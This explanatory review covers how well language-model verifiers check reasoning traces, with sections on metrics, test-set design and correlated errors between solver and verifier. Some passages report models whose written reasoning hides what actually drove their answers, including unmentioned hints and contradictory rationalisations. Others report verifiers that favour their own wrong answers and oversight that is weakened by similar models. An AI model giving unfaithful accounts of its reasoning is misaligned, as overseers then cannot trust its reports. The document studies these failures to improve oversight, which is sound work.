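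1. Finding text that directly supports or contradicts the claim
2. Working out what the document implies
3. Noticing that the document lacks the information
4. Combining information from several places
5. Noticing that the claim is broader or narrower than the document
6. Checking a procedure or sequence step by step

The first pattern dominated. About half the items in one news dataset required combining information, and more than 70% of those in another dataset involved noticing that something was absent. Step-by-step checking accounted for only about 0.9% of items in the dataset where it was most common. Even that overstates its frequency, because the example of this pattern is a cooking instruction that the document repeats almost word for word.

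The study has some weaknesses. The researchers dropped the 21% of items that GPT-4o mini got wrong, which were probably harder than average. The traces come only from GPT-4o mini, and another model might have combined evidence where it quoted a sentence. The chart of overall results shows 27,988 cases of direct matching among 24,100 traces, so it doesn't give the share of traces that used each pattern.

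The main conclusion is still plausible, and it matters to anyone choosing a verifier by its score. A verifier can do well on these items by finding similar wording, but this doesn't help it check the argument about participants over 65, where every number matches the report. A benchmark that presents claims one at a time doesn't test whether a verifier can check the links between steps.

Rao and Callison-Burch illustrate the limits of matching with the claim that water boils at 100 °C and a document that gives 212 °F. MiniCheck-7B, a specialised verifier, wrongly rejects the claim. A smaller verifier that writes out its reasoning accepts it, and the researchers present this as a success. But the written reasoning equates 100 °C with 100 °F before converting correctly, so a check of each step should fail the reasoning even though the verdict is right.

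A small verifier with a billion parameters, trained by the researchers who tested it, made different mistakes in different subjects. On general claims, its most common error was accepting a claim because it shared words with the document. On scientific claims, 41.4% of its errors came from excessive caution, such as rejecting a claim because the document left out one detail. On mathematical claims, 43.2% of its errors were in arithmetic. A verifier's score on news articles is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle clinical trials. Larger models may fail differently.

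### Evidence the trace leaves out

A verifier can catch an omission that leads the solver to write a false sentence. In one GRACE example, the solver wrote that its sources did not mention when the Circus Maximus was built, although one of them gave an era. A verifier can check the sources for a date and find that the sentence is wrong. The omitted footnote in the ibuprofen example is harder to catch because the trace never claims that there were no later cases. It counts 6 cases of stomach pain and concludes that most of the 40 participants had none. The footnote adds 20 cases, bringing the total to 26, so the right label is contradiction.

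Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how well models notice omissions in clinical notes. Each model read the transcript of a consultation and a note about it. The researchers made flawed copies of accurate notes, removing a fact from 293 and adding or altering one in 202. They prompted one model in eight ways. Depending on the prompt, it scored the flawed copy below the accurate one 79% to 94% of the time when a fact was added or altered, and 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, where chance is 50%.

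In practice, a verifier gets one note, without an accurate copy to compare it with. The next table shows how often four of the methods flagged a note in this setting.

| Method | Notes with an omission | Accurate notes |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no question about support and completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Average of eight scores for support and completeness | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Listing the transcript's facts, then checking each one separately | 24.6% | 2.7% |
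| One prompt that lists the facts and then checks them | 36.9% | 6.2% |

Asking whether anything was missing made the model more inclined to judge any note incomplete, but did little to help it distinguish notes with omissions from complete ones. Listing the facts first worked better because it replaced an open question with specific ones, such as whether the note mentions the patient's allergy. But both methods missed most of the omissions, and failed when the missing fact appeared under another heading. Fox and colleagues chose the cut-offs for the two listing methods after seeing the data, which may make those methods look slightly better than they are.

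The ordinary judges answered without reasoning first, so their scores may understate what current models can do. The single prompt in the last row let the model reason before answering. Without that reasoning, the same prompt scored only 0.549 on the paired test. The researchers also run judges of this kind commercially.

Models also miss omissions outside medicine. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify what had been removed from a text, and they did poorly even though the task was simple. Marking the gaps with placeholders improved the results substantially. The suggested explanation is that a model's attention mechanism links pieces of text, and a gap leaves nothing to link to. An auditor can't use placeholders, because placing them correctly requires knowing what is missing. People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing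 AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors, finding a quarter to a third of each.

Unlike a clinical note, a reasoning trace should leave out most of the premise, so the verifier has to look for missing facts that could change the label. The listing method suggests having the verifier list every fact in the premise that bears on the statement before it reads the trace, then check whether the trace deals with each one. For the ibuprofen report, the list would include the footnote. A schema similarly helps the verifier notice missing steps, because "Does the trace name a comparison group?" is easier to answer than "Is anything missing?"

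### Errors in the premise

If the ibuprofen report misprints the trial's sixteen cases as six, a trace that repeats the six is still grounded, and a verifier that approves it has followed its instructions. This is a drawback of telling CARENLI's verifier to judge only the solver's output. Pham and colleagues' strict rule would even penalise a solver for correcting the number to sixteen from its training data, because the step would count as ungrounded.

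According to Jullien and colleagues, CARENLI's epistemic schema ranks conflicting reports by their source and excludes anything impossible or out of order in time. It would catch a report that sixty of the forty participants had stomach pain, but not one that gave six instead of sixteen, because six is plausible and nothing else in the report conflicts with it.

Such errors are common in clinical records. Fox and colleagues compared 98 notes written by clinicians, taken from two public collections, with transcripts of the consultations. They found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts accounted for more than half of the discrepancies in the first collection, but they also found plain errors and cases of false certainty. For example, one note recorded "i think you've got a little contusion" as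 a definite diagnosis.

The same researchers audited three commercial AI products that write notes from consultations, and two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. A solver that read such a note could write that the examination was normal, and a verifier would find a sentence in the note to support it. Only a check against the transcript would reveal the error. An audit report should therefore use a label like "supported by the note", so that a doctor knows which document to doubt if something looks wrong.

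### Traces that hide what drove the answer

A grounded, valid and complete trace may still not record why the model gave its answer. The argument itself is no weaker for that, so someone who only wants to know whether the ibuprofen report supports the statement can rely on a sound count, even if the model wrote it to justify a guess. But the guess matters to someone who uses the trace to predict how the model will handle the next report, which could have the same wording but different numbers.

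To find causes of an answer that the trace doesn't mention, researchers change the input or the trace and see what happens to the answer. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* compared models' answers to questions with and without a hint about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the trace often didn't mention the hint. A verifier that saw only the trace would have no reason to suspect one.

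*Lie to Me* (2026) describes other tests of this kind. In one, researchers edited Claude models' traces by cutting them short, adding mistakes or rewording them. If the answer stays the same, the trace may have had little effect on it. In another, three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason, but the test used only hints in which the user suggests an answer. Some evidence also suggests that a model's internal draft is more faithful than the explanation it shows to users, so an auditor with access to both should check the draft.

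*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without artificial hints, using pairs of opposite yes-or-no questions. A model might answer yes both to whether one river is longer than another and to whether it is shorter, with a different argument each time. Each trace can look reasonable on its own, and the problem becomes obvious only when somebody compares them. Models trained to reason at length did better but still produced some unfaithful traces.

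For problems with numbers, *Detection Is Not Enough* tests the trace more directly. It turns the trace into a small program, changes one quantity in the question and runs the program to predict the new answer. Then it asks the model the changed question. If the model's answer differs from the prediction, the trace poorly describes how the model solves the problem. On a subset of 847 cases with readable traces, the test rejected the trace in 81.4% of the failures that came from a wrong plan or a misread question. Traces that passed had the right answer 60.6% of the time, compared with 31.6% for the whole subset.

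An auditor could test the ibuprofen example the same way, by changing the six cases of stomach pain to 26 and asking again whether most participants had none. A model that used the method in its original trace would now count 14 participants without pain, less than half, and answer contradiction. A model that had guessed from the wording would probably still answer entailment.

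## Measuring how good a verifier is

A verifier's accuracy means little until it is compared with the scores for approving every answer and for rejecting every answer. If the solver's accuracy is *s*, approving everything scores *s* and rejecting everything scores 1 − *s*. For example, if a solver gets 90 of 100 answers right, a program that approves every answer is 90% accurate as a verifier, although it never catches an error. A verifier that actually checks the answers and is 85% accurate would look worse.

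### CARENLI against a constant verdict

In the January 2026 revision of their paper, Jullien and colleagues give the accuracy of CARENLI's verifier for GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek R1. The next table shows the average across the four models, along with the accuracy of the two constant verdicts, which is calculated from the solver's accuracy before the refiner changed anything.

| Family | CARENLI's verifier | Approving everything | Rejecting everything |
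|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 54.1% | 39.7% | 60.3% |
| Compositional | 47.2% | 23.7% | 76.3% |
| Epistemic | 64.9% | 69.6% | 30.4% |
| Risk | 92.2% | 91.6% | 8.4% |

In three of the four families, giving the same verdict every time would have scored higher than the verifier did. In the fourth, the verifier scored 92.2%, but always accepting the solver's answer would have scored 91.6%, because the solver was right that often.

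The comparison is a little unfair, because choosing the better constant verdict requires knowing roughly how often the solver is right in each family. A few dozen labelled answers would be enough to find out, though. Someone who then rejected every causal and compositional answer and approved all the others would average 74.5%, compared with 64.6% for the verifier. (The paper's text gives the verifier's overall mean as 62.1%, which doesn't match its own table.)

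### Working out the hit rate and the false-alarm rate

Two rates describe a verifier better than its accuracy does. The *hit rate* is the share of wrong solver outputs that the verifier rejects, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs it rejects. A verifier that approves everything has 0% for both, and one that rejects everything has 100% for both. The verdicts carry information only if the two rates differ, and a useful verifier's hit rate is higher than its false-alarm rate.

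Jullien and colleagues don't report these rates, but they can be calculated from three figures in the revised paper: the solver's accuracy *s*, the verifier's accuracy *a* and the share *t* of outputs that the verifier rejected. The right answers that the verifier approved count towards both *a* and *s*. Subtracting *s* from *a* therefore leaves the wrong answers it rejected minus the right answers it rejected. The sum of those same two groups is *t*, so

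wrong and rejected = (*a* − *s* + *t*) / 2

right and rejected = (*t* − *a* + *s*) / 2

Dividing the first by 1 − *s* gives the hit rate, and dividing the second by *s* gives the false-alarm rate. With GPT-4.1, for example, the solver was right about 70% of the time, and the verifier was 75.2% accurate and rejected about 18% of outputs. Out of 100 outputs, it therefore rejected between 11 and 12 of the 30 wrong ones and about 6 of the 70 right ones. These are the results for all four models:

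| Model | Verifier accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.3% | 55% | 33% | 22 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.5% | 30% | 22% | 8 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.2% | 38% | 9% | 29 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.4% | 53% | 26% | 27 points |

GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek R1 had almost the same accuracy, but GPT-5.1 caught over half of the wrong answers and DeepSeek R1 caught less than a third. DeepSeek R1's accuracy would have been about three points higher if it had approved every answer. GPT-4.1 had the best accuracy, yet it missed more than 60% of the wrong answers. Still, about 78% of the answers it approved were right, compared with 70% of all the answers it checked. For DeepSeek R1, the share of right answers was only two or three points higher among those it approved than among all those it checked.

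The calculation assumes that the four families are the same size, so that an unweighted average is fair. It also assumes that the revised paper scores verdicts as the first version did, counting a verdict as correct if the verifier rejected an output with a wrong label or approved one with a right label.

Pooling the families also makes the verifier look better than it is. The imaginary auditor never reads a trace and goes by family alone, rejecting all causal and compositional answers and approving the rest. This auditor would have a hit rate of about 78% and a false-alarm rate of about 28%, a difference of 50 points, which is well above that of any of the four models. Part of each model's difference could come from rejecting more answers in the families where the solver does badly. To rule this out, researchers would have to publish both rates for each family.

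### The first version's scores

In the abstract of the first version, from September 2025, Jullien and colleagues wrote that verifiers flag violations "with near-ceiling reliability". They had tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on 80 items, once with the ordinary router and once with the correct family supplied. The 32 resulting verifier scores ranged from 15.6% to 100%.

Another table in the same paper lists the accuracy of the solver's initial answers, and all 32 figures match the verifier's to the decimal. By the formulas above, *a* = *s* means that the verifier rejected exactly as many right answers as wrong ones. The paper describes faults that the verifier found, so it must have rejected some traces, which rules out the possibility that the scores match because it approved everything. Exact ties in 32 separate conditions are otherwise very unlikely, so the most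 likely explanation is that one set of numbers ended up in both tables by mistake. In any case, the scores are no evidence that the verifier could tell right answers from wrong ones.

The paper also states that verifier accuracy often exceeds 70% where solver accuracy is below 50%. But wherever the table lists an initial solver accuracy below 50%, it lists the same figure for the verifier. The revised version is more informative because its verifier scores differ from the solver's.

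### Combining the two rates

Somebody choosing between two verifiers may want a single number. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the difference in the table above, which statisticians call Youden's *J*:

*J* = hit rate − false-alarm rate

*J* is 0 for a verifier that always gives the same verdict and 1 for a perfect verifier, and it doesn't depend on the share of test items that are wrong. *Balanced accuracy*, which is (*J* + 1)/2, gives the same ranking of verifiers on a more familiar scale, where always giving the same verdict scores 50%.

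In one example, two judges look for rule violations in 1,000 responses, 83 of which contain a violation. The last column of the table below is for an added judge that approves every response.

| | Judge A | Judge B | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations caught, out of 83 | 63 | 47 | 0 |
| False alarms, out of 917 | 133 | 69 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| *J* | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0 |

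Accuracy ranks the three in exactly the wrong order for finding violations. Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges to be used for ranking other models by how often they misbehave. Selecting by balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

Their argument for *J* comes from that aim. If a share *x* of a model's outputs is bad, a judge with hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f* will flag a share

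*y* = *hx* + *f*(1 − *x*).

The difference between two solvers' flagged shares is *J* times the difference in their *x*. A verifier with GPT-4.1's *J* of 0.29 would shrink a ten-point gap to about three points.

An auditor who has to decide about individual traces has a different aim, and *J* may then favour the wrong judge. Judge A catches 16 more violations than judge B but raises 64 more false alarms, so A is better only if a missed violation does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm. That is plausible for a drug overdose, where a false alarm takes a few minutes of a pharmacist's time, but less plausible for a customer-service chatbot.

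Scores built from F1 can hide the same trade-off. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests verifiers on the steps of medical reasoning. Its main score averages the F1 for finding bad steps and the F1 for recognising good ones. QwQ-32B scored 39.0 and Meditron3-8B scored 46.8, although they erred in opposite directions. QwQ-32B caught 85.7% of the bad steps but also rejected 84.1% of the good ones, while Meditron3-8B caught only 9.7% of the bad steps and rejected 3.6% of the good ones. Neither is much better than giving every step the same verdict. A model that the researchers trained without examples of errors approved every step and still scored 38.5.

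Separate rates also show which kind of mistake a verifier tends to make. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) calls a mistake *under-critical* if the verifier accepts a flawed solution and *over-critical* if it rejects a sound one. On the very hard mathematics problems of *Hard2Verify*, weaker verifiers made mostly under-critical mistakes and approved nearly everything. On single steps, Llama 3.3 70B had a balanced accuracy of 54.3%, and the harmonic mean of its accuracies on good and bad steps was 18.4%. These two figures imply that it accepted about 98% of the good steps and caught about 10% of the bad ones.

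### Scoring an audit by the final label

A more basic problem with all the figures for CARENLI's verifier is that they depend on whether the solver's label was right, while the verifier's task is to check the facts and the procedure in a trace. Five possible traces for the wound-healing item (40% healed, no control group) show how these measures differ.

| Trace | Label | Facts | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
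| "40% closed, but there is no comparison group, so neutral." | Right | Correct | Correct |
| "60% closed, but there is no comparison group, so neutral." | Right | Incorrect | Correct |
| "Only 40% closed, which is too few to matter, so neutral." | Right | Correct | Incorrect |
| "40% closed, so the cream works: entailment." | Wrong | Correct | Incorrect |
| "Most of the wounds closed, so the cream works: entailment." | Wrong | Incorrect | Incorrect |

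A perfect verifier approves the first trace and rejects the other four. It scores three out of five against the label, because its rejections of the second and third traces count as false alarms. A verifier that approves everything also scores three. If the test scored verdicts on the traces themselves, the perfect verifier would get five and the other would get one.

How much this distorts a score depends on how many right answers come from flawed traces. If that share is *q*, the false-alarm rate measured against labels is

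*qH* + (1 − *q*)*F*,

where *H* is the verifier's hit rate on those flawed traces and *F* is its real false-alarm rate on sound ones. For a perfect verifier, *H* is 1 and *F* is 0, so its apparent false-alarm rate is *q*.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this share for solutions to mathematics problems by twelve open models. Experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of the right answers to school problems, and the share rose with difficulty to 18.8%, 32.2% and 51.8% in three harder collections. On the hardest one, a perfect verifier scored against labels would appear to have a false-alarm rate of over 50%. Newer models make fewer such errors on problems of a given difficulty, but nobody has published the share for CARENLI's items. GPT-5.1's 33% could therefore include many justified rejections.

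Labeling a trace wrong because its final answer is wrong causes less trouble, since such a trace nearly always contains a mistake. In *ProcessBench*, annotators found an error in more than 99% of these solutions. But the label is reliable only if the answer key is right. CARENLI's causal prompt disagrees with the benchmark's template, so a verifier could lose points for approving sound traces.

The compositional items may have a similar problem. GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o-mini got none of them right when answering directly, although random guessing among three labels would get a third right. Jullien and colleagues attribute this to the solvers checking each detail separately, but solvers that applied the strict definition of contradiction would also score badly. Someone would have to read the traces to find out which explanation is correct.

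Label scoring also gives credit for rejections made for the wrong reason. If the solver wrongly answers entailment because it ignored the missing control group, and the verifier rejects the trace over an imaginary factual error, the verdict counts as correct even though the refiner receives a useless critique.

### What a better test set contains

The remedy is to test the verifier on traces in which a person has labelled every step. For CARENLI's kind of audit, the labels should cover facts and procedure separately, as REVEAL's do for facts and logic. The test should require the verifier to name the faulty step, which is much harder than judging the whole trace. In *Hard2Verify*, the small model gpt-oss-20B scored 83.3 (the harmonic mean of its accuracies on right and wrong items) when the researchers combined its step verdicts into one verdict on the whole solution, but only 45.3 when it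 had to find the first error. A program that rejects everything can't do well on this task either, because the position of the first error varies.

The set also needs right answers with bad reasoning, and the surest way to get them is to add errors deliberately. For *MedPRMBench*, language models altered sound medical reasoning in 14 ways, such as inventing a test result, deleting a step that later ones depend on, or removing a safety check. One altered trace invents a result for AFP, a tumour marker, and relies on it in later steps, but still reaches the correct diagnosis of immature teratoma. Each of the 6,500 questions has both a sound trace and an altered one, so researchers can use the set to measure hits and false alarms on the same questions.

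Planting errors also lets researchers measure how often a verifier catches each type of error. The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter verifier on similar data, and it caught 97.5% of the steps with altered numbers but only 68.8% of missing safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites. A single score would hide this weakness, which matters a great deal when auditing whether a procedure was followed. They also measured false alarms by step and by trace. The verifier rejected 4.8% of the good steps in altered traces. If it made these mistakes independently and at the same rate in sound traces, it would flag about a third of them, but it flagged only 2.0%. The false-alarm rate for single steps is therefore a poor predictor of how many sound traces a verifier will reject.

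*Hard2Verify* avoids planted errors because they may not resemble the mistakes that models make naturally. Planted errors can still be hard to find, though. In *EngTrace*, a set of engineering problems, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) planted 60 misstated rules in the reasoning behind correct answers. Their programs flagged none of them, and each of four language models recognised at most about a third. Natural errors were also hard to find. On solutions that experts had labelled step by step, an arithmetic check and a language model together found only 36% of the flawed steps inside correct answers. A good test set would contain both kinds of error, with separate results for each, because the labels on planted errors are certain and natural errors show what the verifier will meet in use.

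Human labels also need checking. Physicians who independently labelled the same steps for *MedPRMBench* agreed on 84.7% of them, so a verifier's disagreement with one physician is weak evidence that the verifier is wrong. Gull and colleagues hid four deliberately faulty items among the problem templates that each expert reviewed, and the experts rejected them all. This precaution takes little effort and would suit a trace audit too.

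Researchers often discard test items that people or models disagree about, which probably makes the test easier than real work. *ProcessBench* dropped about 30% of its solutions because no three of the five annotators gave the same label. *MedPRMBench* kept a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, and dropped 1,600 items where they didn't. Those items may be the ones that require medical knowledge the models lack.

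A hit rate measured on a small test set is imprecise. With 50 flawed traces and a true hit rate of 80%, the measured rate will usually fall between about 69% and 91%. Items written from the same template add less information than the same number of independent items, because a verifier that fails on one tends to fail on the others. Gull and colleagues therefore calculate their margins of error from 150 templates rather than from the thousands of problems they generated. CARENLI's 200 items also come from templates, so margins of error calculated from all 200 could be too narrow.

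The size of the test set matters even more if someone uses the verifier to estimate how many of a solver's traces are flawed. The share it rejects is a biased estimate, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows how to correct it with rates measured on a set that people have also labelled. Solving the earlier equation for *x* gives

*x* = (*y* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*).

The denominator is *J*, which is small for a weak verifier, so errors in the measurements become larger errors in the estimate. With DeepSeek R1's rates of 30% and 22%, a rejection rate of 25% would imply that 37.5% of the answers are wrong, and a rejection rate of 26% would imply 50%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that corrected estimates can become unstable when the labelled set is small, and that diagnostics can reveal an unreliable comparison but cannot fully repair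 one made with a poor judge.

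## When the verifier shares the solver's blind spots

Suppose a solver gets 30 of every 100 answers wrong, and a verifier approves 95% of the right ones. If the verifier misses 20% of the errors, it approves 66.5 right answers and 6 wrong ones on average, so 8% of the approved answers are wrong. If it misses 60% of the errors because it tends to make the same mistakes as the solver, it approves 18 wrong answers, and 21% of the approved answers are wrong. With a solver error rate *e*, a miss rate *m* and a share *a* of right answers approved, the share of approved answers that are wrong is

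*em* / (*em* + (1 − *e*)*a*).

A verifier might miss 20% of the errors that researchers planted or that other models made, but 60% of the errors made by the solver it is checking. The miss rate therefore depends on both the verifier and the solver, and testing the verifier on errors from other sources can make the pair look much safer than it is.

A second verifier helps less if it shares the first one's blind spots. If two verifiers each miss 20% of errors independently, 4% of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, 20% still get through.

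### Models that accept their own mistakes

The most direct test is *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), in which six small open models answered questions about scans and other medical pictures. Each model then judged its own answers in a fresh context, without an answer key. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers.

A verifier that accepts nearly everything will also accept its own mistakes, so this figure alone doesn't show that the errors are linked. The researchers therefore had all six models judge every wrong answer from all six, without revealing which model wrote it, for a total of 122,364 judgements of 20,394 wrong answers. Their analysis allowed for lenient verifiers, for solvers whose mistakes are unusually convincing and for questions that a particular verifier finds hard. Every verifier was still more likely to accept its own errors than other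 models', with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

The models might prefer their own answers whether right or wrong, so Jin and colleagues ran a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On average, the preference was 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, but only three of the six models showed a clear difference. MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio in the main test, favoured its own right answers by 14 points and its own wrong ones by 13. For about half the models, then, a general preference explains the results as well as a shared blind spot does. Either way, a verifier's approval is weaker evidence when the verifier is judging its own answer.

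Sometimes a model could correct an error but doesn't try. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. A model that reads "1 + 1 is 3" in a user's message will usually correct it, but if the same words are in its own answer, it may just stop there. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in its own answer) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message).

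A model that reaches the right answer 20% of the time in the first case and 80% in the second has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so most of these models could fix the error when prompted to recheck it.

Tsui traces the problem to training data. In most of the ordinary fine-tuning collections he examined, the typical example contained no correction words such as "Wait" or "However". Training Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 reasoning-model traces, which often include such corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot.

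The 64.5% figure does not apply directly to a separate verifier, which receives the trace as input, as if it came from a user. This is already the arrangement in which models correct errors more often. In a test closer to verification, Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own in a user's message. The models recovered from only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A verifier could do better, because it only has to reject the wrong answer, whereas Tsui required the model to reach the right one. Still, moving an error into a new conversation helps only if the model knows enough to recognise it.

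### How far a different model helps

The obvious remedy is to use a different model as the verifier. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models on nine benchmarks. They compared a model checking its own answers, a model checking others in its family (such as two sizes of Llama 3) and a model checking other families. Their measure is

verifier gain = (share of approved answers that are right) − (solver accuracy).

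The gain is an estimate of how much accuracy would improve if the solver kept generating answers until the verifier approved one. In the opening example, it is 22 points for the verifier that misses 20% of errors (92% − 70%) and 9 points for the one that misses 60% (79% − 70%).

Verifiers gave the largest gains when checking models from another family and the smallest when checking their own answers. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers when their own written solutions were more similar to the solver's, even when the two models came from different families.

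Strong models may gain so little from self-checking partly because they have already checked their own answers. Lu and colleagues searched the solvers' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, compared with 1 to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Any mistake left in a Qwen3 answer has therefore probably passed one check by the same model.

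Models may be better at checking solutions from other families partly because the errors are easier to spot. A strong model's own mistakes are on problems it finds hard, while weaker models from other families also make obvious mistakes. The medical-image study adjusts for this and still finds that models favour their own errors, so difficulty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A different brand name doesn't guarantee different errors, however. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy:

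*κ* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

Here *c*_obs is how often two models give the same answer, and *c*_exp is how often they would do so by chance, given their accuracy. Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right. By chance, they would both be right 49% of the time and choose the same wrong option 3% of the time, so *c*_exp is 0.52. If they agree on 70% of questions, *κ* is 0.18/0.48, or about 0.38. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

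In one study, nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 51%. If their accuracy was the same on the free-text versions, the judge accepted at least roughly half of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and a third of Llama 3.1 70B's.

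Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A larger survey agrees. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong:

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 60% | 42.3% |
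| Agreement expected from random choice | 33% | 12.7% |
| Change if both models are well above average in accuracy | +14 points | +5 points |
| Change if both come from the same company | +2 points | +7 points |

"Well above average" in the table means one standard deviation above it, and both changes come from the researchers' regression. On HELM, choosing a verifier from another company would make little difference if both models were strong. On Hugging Face, the company mattered more, and sharing a base architecture added another 8 points. Models can also be related without outsiders knowing. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them.

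The link between accuracy and agreement may be partly an artefact. When the answer key is wrong, good models will be marked wrong together for giving the right answer, and such questions make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, to people as well as models, so agreement above the level expected from random choice is weak evidence of shared blind spots.

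Adding more models has limits too, because a panel can't correct an error that all its members make. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on about 12,000 questions with up to ten options, and all 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. On some of these they all chose the same wrong answer, so even a unanimous panel would have been wrong. Newer models may get many of the 160 right, and some of the answer keys may be wrong.

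Using a verifier from a different model family is still a sensible default, because it usually helps and costs little more than using the same model twice. Before relying on the verifier, an auditor can give both models a set of questions with known answers and count how often the verifier makes the same mistake as the solver. This count is better evidence of shared blind spots than which companies made the models.

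### When an error is easier to spot than to avoid

Some evidence points the other way, because models can often recognise a mistake that they also make. In the benchmark behind CARENLI, the models averaged 0.918 on true-or-false questions about the items, but only 0.25 at labelling them. (The later CARENLI paper misquotes the second figure, which is a proportion, as "0.25%".)

The gap was widest for compositional problems, such as the metformin case. The average score on the tasks was 0.04, while every model except the small Llama 3.2 scored at least 0.96 on the true-or-false questions. Guessing would score about 0.33 on the tasks, so it can't explain the gap, but the benchmark's loose definition of contradiction may explain some of it.

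The true-or-false questions also mention the fault. The metformin question included the patient's severe renal impairment, but a verifier reading a trace that approves the dose has to consider her kidney function without that hint.

A schema can supply part of the hint with an instruction to check how the patient's conditions affect the dose. But CARENLI's solver gets the same schema, so the hint gives the verifier no advantage over the model it checks. This may partly explain why the verifiers missed roughly 45% to 70% of wrong answers, despite the high scores on the true-or-false questions. Asking the same model again is also unlikely to help. In the benchmark study, Jullien and colleagues sampled ten answers to each item, and on average 87% had the same label, so most errors were systematic.

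Checking is easier than solving when it requires different work. Filling in a Sudoku can take a long search, but checking a completed one only requires looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from verification on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions that depend on remembered facts. Checking which country a city is in takes the same knowledge as answering the question. Similarly, a verifier that can't detect a fracture in a medical image can't catch a solver's failure to detect it.

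Some checks of reasoning about a document are much easier than the reasoning itself, and others are nearly as hard. A verifier can check "six of the forty participants had stomach pain" by finding one sentence in the ibuprofen report. But to notice that the trace ignored a footnote, or counted all participants when the statement was about those over 65, it has to work out what matters in the report, which is most of the solver's task. Shared blind spots are therefore a bigger problem for omissions and skipped checks than for misquoted numbers.

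### Routing errors that the verifier inherits

A verifier can also share the solver's errors because of how the system is built. If CARENLI's router chooses the wrong family of reasoning, the solver and the verifier both get the wrong schema, and the verifier has no instruction to check that choice.

Suppose the router sends the metformin problem to the causal solver. The causal schema requires a comparison group, and the premise has none, so the solver answers neutral. In its trace, the solver identifies the treatment and the outcome, notes the missing comparison, and draws the conclusion the schema prescribes, so the causal verifier approves both the facts and the procedure. But the benchmark's correct label is contradiction, and neither prompt mentions the patient's kidneys.

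The published results fit this pattern. All four models got none of the misrouted compositional problems right. Jullien and colleagues report that, across all families, the solver was right on 70.8% of correctly routed items and 21.1% of misrouted ones.

The same paper also reports 34.9% for misrouted items. This appears to be an unweighted average of 13 table cells, including a 100% score based on 0.4% of one model's epistemic items, probably a single answer. Weighting the cells by number of items lowers the average to between 20% and 21%, which is the better figure.

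The 50-point gap exaggerates the harm from misrouting, because about half of the misrouted items are compositional problems, which are hard anyway. GPT-5.1 got only 1.2% of them right even when the router chose correctly. A fairer test is to supply the correct family for every item, which raised the solver's average accuracy only from 56.1% to 60.5%. Nearly three-quarters of that gain came from DeepSeek R1 on compositional problems, where its accuracy rose from 40.3% to 91.7%, so routing was a serious bottleneck in that case but a minor one elsewhere.

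The effect of the correct schema on the verifier is less clear. Nearly all the compositional answers from GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o-mini were wrong with or without the correct family, so the verifier's accuracy on them is close to its hit rate. With the correct family, that accuracy rose from 42.7% to 72.5% for GPT-5.1 but fell from 47.2% to 35.3% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers ran this test only once, on about 50 problems per family, so the fall could be due to chance.

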